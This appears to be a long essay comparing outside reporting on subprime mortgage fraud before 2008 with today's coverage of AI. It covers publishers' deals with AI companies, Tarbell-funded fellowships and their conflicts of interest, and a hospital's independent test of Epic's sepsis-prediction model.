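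Many publishers take money from some AI companies while suing others. News Corp licensed its articles to OpenAI in May 2024, in a deal that *The Wall Street Journal* reported could be worth more than $250 million over five years. News Corp later sued the AI search company Perplexity. *The New York Times* has sued OpenAI and Microsoft but licenses its work to Amazon. According to the Tow Center's researchers, some publishers have sued a company that had previously given them money.

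The terms of deals between news publishers and AI companies vary a lot. When *The Guardian*'s owner signed with OpenAI (2025), ChatGPT gained the right to show extended summaries of the paper's articles, with credit and links, and the publisher adopted OpenAI's software across its business. Katz (2026) explains in *AI Is Paying for News, but at What Price?* that CNN announced a multi-year agreement in October 2026, under which Google will pay to use more of CNN's reporting in AI products. Katz adds that payment doesn't necessarily give publishers more control over how readers find their work.

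Axios has gone furthest. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to pay for four of its local newsrooms, in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville, the first newsrooms the company had funded directly, according to Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025). Axios's chief executive, Jim VandeHei, had recently criticised the "welfare-state mentality" of media companies that begged OpenAI and Google for money.

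By August 2026 the plan covered thirteen newsletters. Columbia Journalism Review's *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* describes the three-year deal, in which OpenAI pays to start the newsletters and gives Axios free use of its tools, and in return can train its models on Axios's free articles. VandeHei wants to find out whether AI can do everything a local newsletter needs apart from the journalism. Robert Sanchez, a Colorado reporter who had lived through years of layoffs, saw one of the new jobs as a life raft, but critics object that OpenAI gets to choose which local news organisations survive.

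Axios has disclosed the agreement in its stories about OpenAI and stated that it has editorial independence. In its report on TBPN, Axios warned that the show could turn into ordinary company marketing. The *Journal* broke the news of the show's sale while News Corp was taking OpenAI's money. These examples show that a deal doesn't stop an outlet from publishing awkward stories, but they can't show whether an editor decided not to pursue one.

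A licensing deal also puts pressure on a publisher at different times than advertising does. A car dealer can cancel next week's ad, whereas an AI company that has signed a contract for several years has less to threaten the publisher with until renewal. But few companies can pay for licences on this scale, so a publisher that loses a deal has few other buyers to approach. A local newsletter that still depends on OpenAI when its contract runs out will be in a weak position to investigate, say, a school district's contract for ChatGPT.

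#### The argument at *The Atlantic*

*The Atlantic* licensed its articles to OpenAI in 2024, and its website published an essay by one of its editors calling the deal a devil's bargain. The phrase has come up in interviews with its chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, including TechStuff's *How to be a (Rational!) Techno-Enthusiast w/ Nicholas Thompson* (2025). Thompson argued that such deals would help publishers who had gone to court. Willison explains in *Why The Atlantic signed a deal with OpenAI* that they set a market price for journalism. American courts weigh whether unlicensed copying damages the market for a work, and a publisher can show that damage more easily if other companies are paying for licenses.

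The quarrel in 2026 was over Thompson's podcast, *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*. Atlantic Re:think, the studio that makes the company's sponsored content, produces the podcast, and its page is in the magazine's sponsored section. Thompson has interviewed Altman and other prominent guests. Tani reported that staff thought these bookings, intentionally or not, undercut the newsroom's attempts to get interviews, and that the podcast had caused friction with the editor, Jeffrey Goldberg.

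Thompson says at the start of each episode that the podcast is separate from the newsroom, and has said elsewhere that he gets no warning of big stories. Goldberg reports to the magazine's board, which limits what a chief executive can demand. Owens thinks the arrangement is harmless and points out that the sponsorship money goes to the company (*The Atlantic's CEO enters his influencer era*, 2026).

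The staff have a reasonable complaint even if Thompson never interferes, because a friendly interview makes it easier for an executive to turn down reporters. The magazine is at least in a good position to say no to an AI company. The notes to the Channels with Peter Kafka episode *The Atlantic's CEO on AI, Billionaire Owners, and Moonlighting as a Creator* describe it as profitable, with 1.6 million subscribers.

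#### A lawsuit is a financial interest too

A publisher that is suing an AI company gains if a court, and perhaps the public, sees the company as a thief. USA Today Co. is demanding roughly as much from OpenAI as News Corp hoped to earn from it, so the two publishers have opposite stakes of similar size. Some publishers also campaign on the issue. Reuters Institute's *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger* reports a June 2026 speech in which Sulzberger called the news business "too quiet, too passive and too fragmented" in responding to AI companies.

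The *Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, but there is little sign so far that the suit turned the paper against the industry. Barakat sampled its AI coverage starting the following month, and two-thirds of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. The *Times* also mentions the suit in articles about OpenAI. Publishers with licensing deals should disclose them too, so that readers can compare the stories of a paper that is suing OpenAI with those of one that is selling to it.

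### Grants from AI companies and from people who fear AI

OpenAI also gives journalism money without licensing any articles. In July 2026 it promised another $5 million, and $3 million in credits for its technology, to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). In September, OpenAI (2026) announced a programme with journalism schools at the City University of New York and Northwestern University. In October its foundation gave $50 million to 163 non-profits, 29 of them in journalism.

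Facebook and Google each committed more than $250 million to journalism over three years, and Facebook's parent company later ended most of its funding, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Sarabeth Berman, who runs the American Journalism Project, has accepted that AI companies might end their funding too. A newsroom that has hired people with a grant has a reason to keep the donor happy, even if the donor never asks for anything.

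Donors who worry about AI's dangers also pay for journalism, mainly through Tarbell. Its fellowships give early-career reporters training, a nine-month placement in a newsroom such as Bloomberg, *The Guardian* or *Time*, and up to $70,000. Rocket Drew of The Information is a former fellow. Tarbell's largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which spends heavily on AI safety and manages the fortunes of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

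Some of these donors have also invested in the AI industry. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round. He is also the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has given Tarbell between $100,000 and $1 million. Critics of Tarbell usually complain about its donors' beliefs, but a donor's stake in a company that Tarbell's fellows cover is a more ordinary conflict of interest.

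#### OpenAI's complaint to NBC

A Tarbell fellow wrote NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (October 2025). OpenAI, which was fighting a lawsuit with Elon Musk, had subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, and they considered the subpoenas intimidation. One of the groups in the story, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns on AI risk and is among Tarbell's donors.

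Tani (2025) revealed in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC about who paid the reporter. NBC then added a disclosure. OpenAI was right that readers should have known from the start. But it didn't dispute the article's facts, and unlike most AI coverage, the article was about what a named company had done. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that the centre never directs its fellows' assignments or angles, and several newsrooms said their own editors supervise the fellows.

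The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed what the 2025 fellows published and found that safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. The subjects it treated as suspect included deepfakes, biased models, chatbots that might encourage self-harm, and data centres' energy use. Many reporters without a fellowship also write about these subjects. The Examiner didn't compare the fellows with other AI reporters, so its review can't show that the money changed their coverage.

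The Tarbell Center's own fundraising appeal is stronger evidence of a point of view. Among the reasons newsrooms cover AI badly, it lists journalists' scepticism that AI could transform society within 20 years or threaten it on a large scale. This doesn't show what any fellow will write, but an organisation that sees scepticism as a problem may choose applicants who don't share it. That could shape coverage without anyone telling fellows what to write.

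Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the outside evaluator Apollo Research, recommended a $10,000 grant to Tarbell in a comment on the appeal. He wrote that fellows who had interviewed him had read the research, often asked critical questions, and made fewer errors than most journalists he had dealt with. Hobbhahn is hardly neutral, because he is a source whose work the fellows cover. His comment shows how easily the same few people can end up as sources, donors and judges on a small beat.

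The fellowship grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. If only a few dozen reporters cover AI full time, 16 more is a large addition. NBC announced big layoffs in October 2025, about a month after its fellow arrived. Tani thinks editors should hesitate before taking reporters from a funder with a view on the story. Tani's employer, Semafor, briefly hosted a fellow and published none of the fellow's work.

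AI companies spend far more on the news business than Tarbell does. In late 2025 Tarbell was trying to raise $6.4 million, a small fraction of what OpenAI reportedly paid for TBPN. But OpenAI's grants go largely to local news, whose reporters may rarely write about the company, while nearly all of Tarbell's money pays for writing about AI. In June 2026 Tarbell offered grants of up to $20,000 for individual stories, and accountability reporting on frontier AI companies was one of the six subjects it wanted (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*). The largest grant would cover about three and a half months of work at the rate of a fellow's stipend, half the time Hudson spent on Citigroup.

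Some newsrooms receive both kinds of money. *The Guardian*, *Time* and *The Verge* have all hosted Tarbell fellows, and their publishers have signed deals with OpenAI. The two interests don't necessarily cancel out, because the fellowship funding could affect which stories a fellow proposes, while the OpenAI deal could affect which stories a publisher worries about.

#### Disclosing a conflict or avoiding it

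Some reporters also have personal ties to AI companies. Casey Newton opened *What was Hard Fork?* (2026) by telling readers that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Tarbell's own publication, Transformer, has stricter rules. Under its *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025), a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not cover that company directly and must disclose the tie when writing about its competitors. Staff also may not own shares in companies the publication covers.

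Disclosure keeps a knowledgeable reporter on the beat and lets readers discount what he writes. Recusal removes the temptation, but a one-person newsletter has no colleague to take over. Larger organisations can also appoint someone to question their arrangements in public. NPR's public editor did this for the show that Newton hosts with Kevin Roose, in *'Machine Gods,' NPR's new podcast about AI, is a unique business deal* (McBride, 2026).

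### Comparing coverage before and after a deal

The examples of tough stories and the list of payments can't show whether deals change coverage. A researcher could test this by counting investigations of OpenAI before and after the signing date, both at outlets that signed with it and at similar outlets that didn't.

The outlets without deals matter as a comparison because AI companies keep growing. Suppose 20 outlets published 80 investigations of OpenAI in the year before their deals and 80 in the year after, while 20 similar outlets without deals went from 80 to 120 because OpenAI was giving reporters more to investigate. The outlets that signed would then have published about 40 fewer than expected, even though their total didn't change. The comparison needs many outlets because a drop from four investigations to two at one outlet could easily be chance.

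A shortage of money may lead a publisher both to sign a deal with OpenAI and to lay off its investigative team in the same year, which would reduce its investigations of every company. The researcher should also count the same outlet's investigations of Google, Anthropic and Meta. If only its investigations of OpenAI fell, the deal would be the most likely cause.

Piper and Pearman's data could be a starting point here too, because it includes *The Wall Street Journal*, whose owner signed a deal with OpenAI in May 2024, and *The New York Times*, whose owner had already sued OpenAI. But it covers only four months after the *Journal*'s deal. Google's October 2026 deals may suit the method better, since hundreds of publications joined at about the same time, but the researcher would have to find similar publications that didn't join.

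The same approach would test the complaints about Tarbell. A researcher could compare a fellow's articles with those of colleagues on the same desk in the same months, and record each article's subject and evidence. Fellows might write more about human extinction and also obtain more documents that companies had kept private, and an editor would then have to weigh one against the other.

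## Who saw the mortgage risks from outside

Some of the best reporting on subprime lenders appeared in publications with far less money than *The Wall Street Journal* or *Fortune*. Mike Hudson had covered the business since the early 1990s, but most people ignored his work because it ran mainly in small publications, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Richard Lord wrote about city affairs for a Pittsburgh weekly. Both relied on people business reporters seldom called. In his book extract in the Columbia Journalism Review, Dean Starkman writes that state regulators, borrowers' lawyers, community groups, cheated customers and, above all, former employees could see the problem.

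The people on Starkman's list saw fraud. Some economists and investors saw a price bubble, with houses costing more than they were worth. A few people, including Gillian Tett in her reporting on credit derivatives, saw a fragile financial system in which a moderate loss could spread from firm to firm. Someone could be right about one of these and know nothing about the others. For example, a borrower whose lender had invented her income did not know what Merrill Lynch was holding.

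### Reporters who started with borrowers

*Banking on Misery*, Hudson's 2003 investigation of Citigroup in Southern Exposure, opens with Maria Flores of Atlanta. In July 2002 she took out a $17,398 mortgage at 17.99% interest from CitiFinancial, Citigroup's main subprime lender. Nearly all of it replaced an earlier loan from the same company, and she paid $304 in fees to get $93.45 in new money.

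The problems one borrower describes may be the fault of a single branch, so Hudson also used Citigroup's own figures. The company had promised to move subprime customers with good credit into cheaper loans. It identified more than 25,000 who qualified and had moved 110 of them by the end of 2002.

He also had sworn statements. The Federal Trade Commission had sued Associates, a lender Citigroup had bought, and Citigroup argued that the case should end because Associates no longer existed. The commission responded with affidavits from two former managers who said CitiFinancial was just as bad. One of them, Gail Kubiniec, said that the more gullible a customer seemed, the more insurance she tried to add to the loan. Citigroup called the allegations an affront to its employees. When another former employee, Steve Toomey, accused the company of falsifying borrowers' files, Citigroup replied that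 he had complained only after it refused to pay him the money he demanded. It also said it could confirm only two isolated incidents.

Hudson's article won a Polk Award, a major journalism prize, but the national business press did not follow it up. The *Columbia Journalism Review* lists a May 2004 *New York Times* report that the Federal Reserve had ordered a Citigroup unit to pay $70 million over loan abuses. Regulators had Toomey's affidavit by then, so the article may have had no influence on the penalty.

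Lord began with local court records. AlterNet's *Loan Shark Attack* reports that foreclosures filed by lenders in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, rose from 2,034 in 1998 to 4,015 in 2002. A little over a year after the lender Household agreed to its $484 million settlement with the states, the Pittsburgh City Paper checked whether the company had reformed. The paper described Marlene Valente, a 70-year-old widow who owed Household $77,184 on a house that the county valued at $43,400. She couldn't sell or refinance, and she gave up the house.

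The paper then examined nearly 30,000 recent Household mortgages listed in the company's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. It found that 16% were for more than the property was worth. Of the borrowers, 42% had credit scores that could have qualified them for bank loans at or near normal rates, but only 18% paid less than 8%, at a time when average rates were between 6% and 7%.

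The paper also named buyers of Household's securities, including Citigroup, Merrill Lynch, Fidelity and several large insurers. Three Pittsburgh-area banks with links to those investments, PNC, Mellon and National City, had helped fund a local campaign against predatory lending. All three declined to comment. The city weekly had connected Wall Street to subprime lenders in a few paragraphs, using public files. Starkman could not find a national outlet that investigated that connection from 2004 to 2006.

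#### Two investigations of Ameriquest

Two newspapers investigated Ameriquest, then the largest subprime lender, in the weeks before it sponsored the 2005 Super Bowl halftime show. Pittsburgh City Paper's *Penalizing Homeowners* used securities filings to analyse 90,820 Ameriquest loans made between July 2003 and November 2004. About 44% of the borrowers spent 40% to 55% of their income on payments. Nearly three-quarters had rates that could rise, usually by up to six percentage points, but never fall below where they started. Two-thirds would pay a penalty if they sold or refinanced in the first three years.

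The Los Angeles Times' *Workers Say Lender Ran ‘Boiler Rooms’* (2005), by Hudson and Scott Reckard, gave more evidence about how Ameriquest made those loans. Thirty-two former employees said they had seen or taken part in improper practices, mostly in 2003 and 2004. Lisa Taylor, who had worked in Sacramento, described colleagues using a brightly lit Coke machine to trace signatures. A borrower's widow alleged that the company had invented a music school to explain the income of her husband, who was 79 and dying of cancer and had never played an instrument.

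Eight of the 32 had made their claims in connection with lawsuits. The reporters found most of the others through people who had worked in the same offices, so they would not depend on people fighting the company in court. They also quoted a former employee who disputed the account of his branch and another who believed nothing illegal had happened.

They asked two government agencies how many complaints customers had filed from 2000 to 2004:

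| Lender | Federal Trade Commission | California Department of Corporations |
|---|---|---|
| Ameriquest | 466 | 134 |
| Full Spectrum, owned by Countrywide | 101 | 21 |
| New Century | 51 | 39 |

Size explains some of the gap. New Century also lent mostly through brokers, so angry customers might have blamed the brokers instead. Comparing shares of loans avoids part of this problem. Nearly one in nine Ameriquest mortgages in 2004 replaced an Ameriquest loan less than two years old, a higher share than at any of six competitors. Ameriquest said those customers had approached the company.

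Starkman credits the paper's coverage with helping to bring about the multistate investigation that ended in a $325 million settlement. That is doubtful, because the states had already started investigating when the *Times* published in February 2005. According to American Banker's *Under Scrutiny, Ameriquest Details Procedures*, published in mid-2005, Ameriquest had disclosed the states' inquiry in a bond filing a year earlier, and hardly anyone had noticed. In March 2005, *American Banker* reported that 25 attorneys general were investigating. The coverage may still have brought witnesses forward and added to the pressure, since more states joined afterwards.

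The *Los Angeles Times*' "Ameriquest Prepares to Settle States' Probe" reports that Ameriquest set aside $325 million while denying wrongdoing. The Washington State Attorney General's Office said the states had alleged inflated appraisals and invented incomes, and that managers had encouraged staff to watch *Boiler Room*, a film about stock swindlers. Former employees had told the *Times* about the film a year earlier.

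The payment was about 0.4% of the $82.7 billion that Ameriquest and its sister company lent in 2004. The group made at least $80.6 billion in high-interest loans between 2005 and 2007, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Citigroup bought what was left of the group in August 2007.

### States, community groups and appraisers

State officials learned about bad loans from complaints. Attorneys general Tom Miller of Iowa, who led the Ameriquest investigation, and Roy Cooper of North Carolina had made fighting predatory lending central to their work. Their Illinois counterpart, Lisa Madigan, later told Congress that her consumer-fraud lawyers had warned her of a terrible wave of foreclosures "years before it made the headlines", as quoted in Zirkin's (2009) testimony for the Leadership Conference on Civil Rights. Zirkin also quotes a *New York Times* report that Edward Gramlich, a Federal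 Reserve governor, privately urged the Fed around 2000 to examine mortgage lenders affiliated with national banks. Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, rebuffed him.

Property appraisers had warned even more plainly. From 2000, thousands signed a petition about lenders who pressed them to overstate home values, according to New Economic Perspectives' *Two Sentences that Explain the Crisis* (2013). Reckard's *More Mortgage Lenders Targeted* (January 2006) reported that 55% of appraisers in a 2003 survey said they had felt such pressure. A false appraisal matters to investors as well as borrowers, because the lender sells the house when the borrower stops paying.

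Community groups were among the earliest critics, but lenders could win them over. ACORN, a national group that organised poor neighbourhoods, called Ameriquest's lenders "slimy mortgage predators" in the late 1990s. In July 2000 it made peace with the company in return for a promise of $360 million in cheap loans, most of which Ameriquest never made. The Federal Trade Commission soon dropped an inquiry into Ameriquest, and other advocates, including the Leadership Conference, for which Zirkin later testified, praised the company as a progressive force. ACORN also dropped a lawsuit against Household and agreed to stop calling it a predatory lender after Household promised up to $72 million to help borrowers. That deal helped some people, but a reporter who phoned either group for a comment would have heard less criticism than the borrowers' papers justified.

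The Center for Responsible Lending published the best-known forecast, *Losing Ground*, in December 2006. The study covered more than six million subprime loans made since 1998, and used the foreclosure rates of older loans and forecasts of local house prices to project what would happen to newer ones. It projected that about one in five subprime loans made in 2005 and 2006 would fail, and that 2.2 million families in total had lost or would lose their homes to subprime foreclosures. The industry called the forecast too pessimistic, but the outcome was worse than projected. Nassar, testifying for the centre, cited its finding that black and Latino borrowers received a disproportionate share of subprime loans even when their credit scores were similar to those of white borrowers.

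By December 2006, however, house prices had stopped rising and some small lenders were in trouble. The forecast could still have helped a reader avoid buying a mortgage security, but it came too late for people who had taken out mortgages in 2005.

### People who doubted the prices or the banks

Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, gave the clearest warning that the financial system was fragile. In August 2005 he presented *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* at the Federal Reserve's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, which that year celebrated Greenspan's career. He drew on bank data and on how firms paid their managers. A manager who earns a bonus for beating rivals has a reason to take risks that bring small gains in most years and large losses in rare bad ones, because the bonus arrives long before the loss. If many managers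 take the same risk, they will all need to sell at once.

Rajan also doubted that banks had really passed their risks to others. He warned that if banks held hidden losses, they might stop lending to each other, as they did in August 2007. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the paper's premise misguided. The official view was closer to that of Ben Bernanke, who as a Federal Reserve governor in 2002 had called the banking system "healthy and well-regulated", in a speech quoted by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. But Rajan did not say that subprime mortgages would start the trouble, or when it would start, so a reporter who accepted his argument would still have had to find out which banks held which risks.

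A few investors had examined the loans. Michael Burry, a former doctor who ran a small fund in California, read the prospectuses of mortgage securities, the same kind of public filing Lord used. According to Michael Lewis's *The Big Short* (2010), he noticed that in one lender's pools the share of interest-only loans, on which the borrower at first repays none of the debt, rose from about 6% in early 2004 to more than 17% late that year.

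In May 2005 Burry began buying credit default swaps, which work like insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the bond fails. At a fee of 2% a year on $100 million of bonds, an investor who buys two years too early pays $4 million before collecting anything, and clients may lose patience first. Some of Burry's clients tried to withdraw their money in 2006, and he blocked part of the withdrawals.

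John Paulson, a New York hedge fund manager, relied more on house prices. His analyst Paolo Pellegrini calculated that they had risen about 1.4% a year faster than inflation from 1975 to 2000 and about 7% a year since, and that they would have to fall by almost 40% to return to the old trend. Prices fell by much less than that, but the fall was enough for Paulson's fund to make about $15 billion in 2007.

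Investors like these had reason to keep quiet until they had finished buying cheap protection, and to talk afterward. The *Journal* did report in October 2006 that people were betting on mortgage defaults. In October 2007 Paulson gave $15 million to the Center for Responsible Lending. Critics then accused the center of serving short sellers, but it had published its forecast ten months before the donation.

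#### Insiders who knew

Some people inside the lenders also saw the problem, although Starkman says it was plain to outsiders and not to financial executives. On 1 September 2004 Angelo Mozilo, the head of Countrywide, wrote to his executives about "a clear deterioration in the credit quality of loans being originated", at Countrywide and at other lenders, according to National Mortgage Professional's *FCIC Report*. Less than four months later the *Journal* published its feature on Countrywide's mortgages for the masses. The most useful witnesses in both of Hudson's investigations were former employees of the lenders, who had learned what they knew while working there.

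### Why enforcement helps reporters

Hudson's Citigroup article shows the link Starkman draws between regulation and reporting. Kubiniec gave her statement because a federal agency had sued Citigroup, and the agency needed it because Citigroup fought back. In such a case, lawyers compel companies to hand over documents, witnesses testify under oath, and reporters can read the file. American law also generally protects newspapers that accurately report allegations in court documents, so an editor can publish a story about forged loan papers with less risk of a libel suit. The article may then prompt more customers and employees to come forward, giving regulators new evidence.

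From about 2004 the federal government interrupted this exchange. That January the Comptroller of the Currency issued a rule freeing national banks from many state lending laws. Federal officials promoted this as an advantage of a federal charter, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission quoted one as saying, "Immunity from many state laws is a significant benefit." Michigan, with the support of the other states, sought the right to examine the books of Wachovia's mortgage subsidiary and lost in the Supreme Court in 2007. Whenever a state could not open an inquiry, reporters lost the affidavits it would have produced.

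Ameriquest is the best evidence for the theory, though Starkman doesn't use it this way. It had no federal bank charter, so the states could still pursue it, and it was the subject of the only major national investigation of a lender that he found between 2004 and 2006. That *Times* story drew on a Connecticut case against the company as well as private lawsuits. But the states could also pursue New Century, and no national paper investigated it in those years. Private suits also continued, including those Hudson later used to write about Lehman, so the federal retreat made reporting harder but not impossible.

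Plenty of official material on mortgage fraud was public in the meantime. In September 2004 the FBI warned that mortgage fraud could become an epidemic, and the House Committee on Financial Services' *Mortgage Fraud and Its Impact on Mortgage Lenders* (2004) records a hearing held on 7 October. Its title presents lenders as the victims, which many were not. Fulmer (2010), from a company that sold fraud-detection tools, cites a November 2005 *Chicago Tribune* story headlined "Mortgage Fraud Is the Thing to Do Now" and a federal assessment published a year later. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of the Consumer Advisory Council Meeting* shows that its advisers discussed subprime lending and unusual mortgages in June 2006 while Bernanke, by then the chairman, was present.

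Banks had also been reporting possible mortgage fraud to the government. The number of reports rose 20-fold between 1996 and 2005, according to an Inquiry Commission finding quoted in emptywheel's blog post *Working Thread on FCIC Report* (2011). The individual reports are confidential, so a journalist could learn that banks' suspicions were increasing but not whom they suspected. A prosecution would have made the names public in court.

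#### Who usually exposes a fraud

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales tested the wider pattern in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). They collected 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who had exposed each one. Employees accounted for 17% of the detections, the media for 13%, industry regulators (such as those for energy or health) for 13%, auditors for 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission for 7%.

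Dyck and colleagues credit the media with revealing a much smaller share of frauds than the nearly one-third in Greg Miller's research, which Chris Roush cited in defence of business journalism. Miller also counted articles that repeated what an analyst or a lawsuit had already alleged, while Dyck and colleagues credited whoever revealed the fraud first. Reporters seem to spread other people's discoveries about as often as they make their own, which is another reason they need lawsuits to draw on.

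Of the employees who exposed fraud and whose names became public, 82% lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed. Money also influenced whether employees spoke up. In health care, where a law lets employees who expose fraud against the government keep part of what it recovers, they revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards. A loan officer who reported a forged signature on a private mortgage in 2005 could expect no reward and could lose commissions, which raised some salaries at Ameriquest above $100,000.

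The study covers frauds that were eventually caught, mostly against shareholders, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a cheated borrower was to be heard. Hudson did spend his time where its findings suggest a reporter should.

### The warnings that were wrong or early

Searching backwards from the crash makes it easy to find people who were right. The economists Kristopher Gerardi, Christopher Foote and Paul Willen tried to avoid this in *Reasonable People Did Disagree* (2010) by reviewing what economists wrote about house prices during the boom. Many saw no bubble, and others thought some cities looked overpriced but wouldn't commit themselves. The few who argued firmly for a bubble often did so years before the peak and lost credibility, or gave reasons that later data contradicted. Some expected prices to be most unstable where zoning or geography limited building, but many of the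 largest swings came in places that were building fastest, such as Las Vegas and Phoenix.

Dean Baker, an economist in Washington, warned of a housing bubble in August 2002. He was right that prices were out of line with rents and would fall, but they first rose for about four more years. Even at its low in 2012, the standard national index, unadjusted for inflation, was higher than when he wrote. A family that took his warning as advice not to buy could reasonably have felt misled in 2005.

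Charles Himmelberg, Christopher Mayer and Todd Sinai compared the yearly cost of owning a home with the cost of renting one and found little evidence of a bubble at the end of 2004. An owner's yearly cost includes interest, property tax and repairs, minus the expected rise in the home's value. If a house would rent for $15,000 a year and owning costs 6% of its price, the two costs are equal at a price of $250,000. If interest rates fall and owning costs 5%, the house is worth $300,000. If buyers instead expect its value to rise one percentage point a year more slowly, owning costs 7%, and the house is worth about $214,000. Low interest rates could therefore justify high prices, but that conclusion depended on a forecast of how fast prices would rise.

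Mayer later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the rise in American house prices looked unremarkable beside Europe's. Greenspan told Congress in June 2005 that a national housing bubble did not appear likely, though he conceded that riskier mortgages were pushing prices to unsustainable levels in some places. Neither view was foolish at the time, and a fair reporter would have had to print both.

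There was much less disagreement about what a fall would do to the loans. Gerardi, Willen and two other colleagues, in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (2008), reproduced a forecast that analysts at Lehman Brothers had made in August 2005 for a typical pool of subprime mortgages:

| What house prices do | Probability Lehman gave it | Share of the pool lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rise 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
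| Rise 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
| Slow to 5% a year by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
| Stay flat for three years, then rise 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

The average loss, weighted by the probabilities, is about 6%. Lehman's analysts knew that falling house prices would produce losses nearly three times as large, but they gave this "meltdown" scenario only a 5% chance. The scenario assumed that prices would fall by only about 14%, and they eventually fell by more than a fifth. The analysts' error was in the probabilities, which no reporter could have checked. But in 2005 reporters could have written about the projected losses in the last column.

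### Telling good warnings from bad ones

Claims about fraud were the easiest to check because they concerned things that had already happened, such as whether Ameriquest's staff had traced signatures. If house prices had risen for another ten years, more borrowers would have refinanced out of their loans and fewer investors would have lost money, but the signatures would still have been forged. Hudson and Lord therefore pass the hindsight test in a way that the price forecasters don't, because we can tell they were right without knowing about the crash.

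The reporters' evidence could not show that every lender behaved this way, and some of it could have misled them. Regulators in Georgia and Delaware said in 2005 that they had received few complaints about Ameriquest. Former employees may hold grudges, and borrowers' lawyers earn fees. The reporters therefore looked for agreement between people who had no contact with each other. Former staff in Kansas and Michigan described the same pressure to close loans as staff in California, and customers' lawsuits in more than 20 states alleged similar tricks. The loan data, which none of these people controlled, supported their accounts.

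A reporter could also have tested the industry's replies. Ameriquest told the Los Angeles Times (2005) that all lenders fight fraud "because it costs them money". The Mortgage Bankers Association's chief economist, Doug Duncan, told Reckard that investors would punish a lender that sold them tainted loans by taking their money elsewhere. If he was right, investors should have demanded more interest on Ameriquest's bonds, relative to other subprime bonds, when the investigation became public. *American Banker* found that between late February and mid-June 2005 the extra interest they demanded rose by 0.03 percentage points, exactly as much as on other subprime bonds. Investors hadn't punished Ameriquest as Duncan predicted, perhaps because they judged the allegations false or too small to matter.

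Lenders also pointed to low foreclosure rates. Ameriquest's was only 2% in mid-2004, but the company warned in its filings that the rate would be higher if so many of its loans weren't new. Two-thirds were less than 18 months old. If nearly all of the 9,504 loans in foreclosure came from the older third, the rate among those was about 6%. A non-profit lender in Chicago also served people whom banks had turned away, but it taught them about credit first and gave them fixed rates. It had eight foreclosures on about 1,500 loans in six years, which undermined the claim that such borrowers were bound to fail at high rates.

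None of this settled what the government should do. Jack Guttentag, a retired finance professor, told the *City Paper* that if 40 of 100 such loans were the borrowers' best option, he wouldn't take those loans away to protect the other 60 borrowers. A reporter could accept his argument and still want to know why those 60 had signed.

The best a reporter could do with a house price forecast was ask for a date, a size and a reason that someone could check later, and look up what the forecaster had said before. By 2005, Baker had been early for three years, which a reporter could easily have mistaken for being wrong. A reporter would have learned more by asking both an optimist and a pessimist what would happen to a pool of loans if prices stopped rising. Both could have answered that question, and Lehman had already done the calculation.

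Rajan's warning was the hardest to test because it depended on which risks banks had kept and how much they owed one another, and much of that was private. But reporters could have asked the firms on Lord's list of investors how much they held and what they would lose if prices stayed flat. The *City Paper* asked PNC, Mellon and National City about their links to Household and got no answer. A national paper could have asked more firms and named those that didn't answer.

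## Who has found AI risks from outside

The reporters who exposed subprime lenders worked from court files, securities filings and former employees. People outside the AI companies have used the same kinds of sources, and some that mortgage reporters never had, such as users' saved chatbot conversations, to find harm to users, false claims and bad decisions by managers. Facts about unreleased models have mostly come from the companies or from evaluators they granted access, and once from a victim.

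### A hospital checks its supplier

Epic Systems makes the software many American hospitals use to keep patient records. Hundreds of hospitals also used its model for scoring each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic told customers that, given one patient who develops sepsis and one who doesn't, the model would give the first a higher score between 76% and 83% of the time. Random guessing would do so half the time.

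Wong, Singh and colleagues (2021), at the University of Michigan, tested the claim on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and reported a figure of 63% in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays. At the alert level the hospital had chosen, the model flagged 6,971 stays, 843 of which involved sepsis. It missed two-thirds of the cases, and about seven in eight alerts were false.

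Epic replied that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital must do before using the model. Tuning the alert level would not have helped much. A lower level catches more cases but raises more false alarms, and the 63% stays the same because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Retraining the model on a hospital's own patients could raise that figure. In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now recommended this retraining.

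Another Michigan team, Kamran and colleagues (2024), re-examined the original version of the model in *NEJM AI*. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the team counted scores from the whole hospital stay. When they counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test for infection, the figure fell to 53%. Much of the model's apparent skill came from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

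The researchers could do the analysis without Epic's help because the hospital held both the scores and the records of who fell ill. A newspaper couldn't have done it, since those records are private. Schools, courts and insurers that use AI hold similar records, and reporters can ask them whether anyone has compared the predictions with what happened. Since January 2025 a federal rule has required makers of certified health record software to tell hospitals how its predictive models were built and tested, though in December 2025 the health department proposed dropping the requirement.

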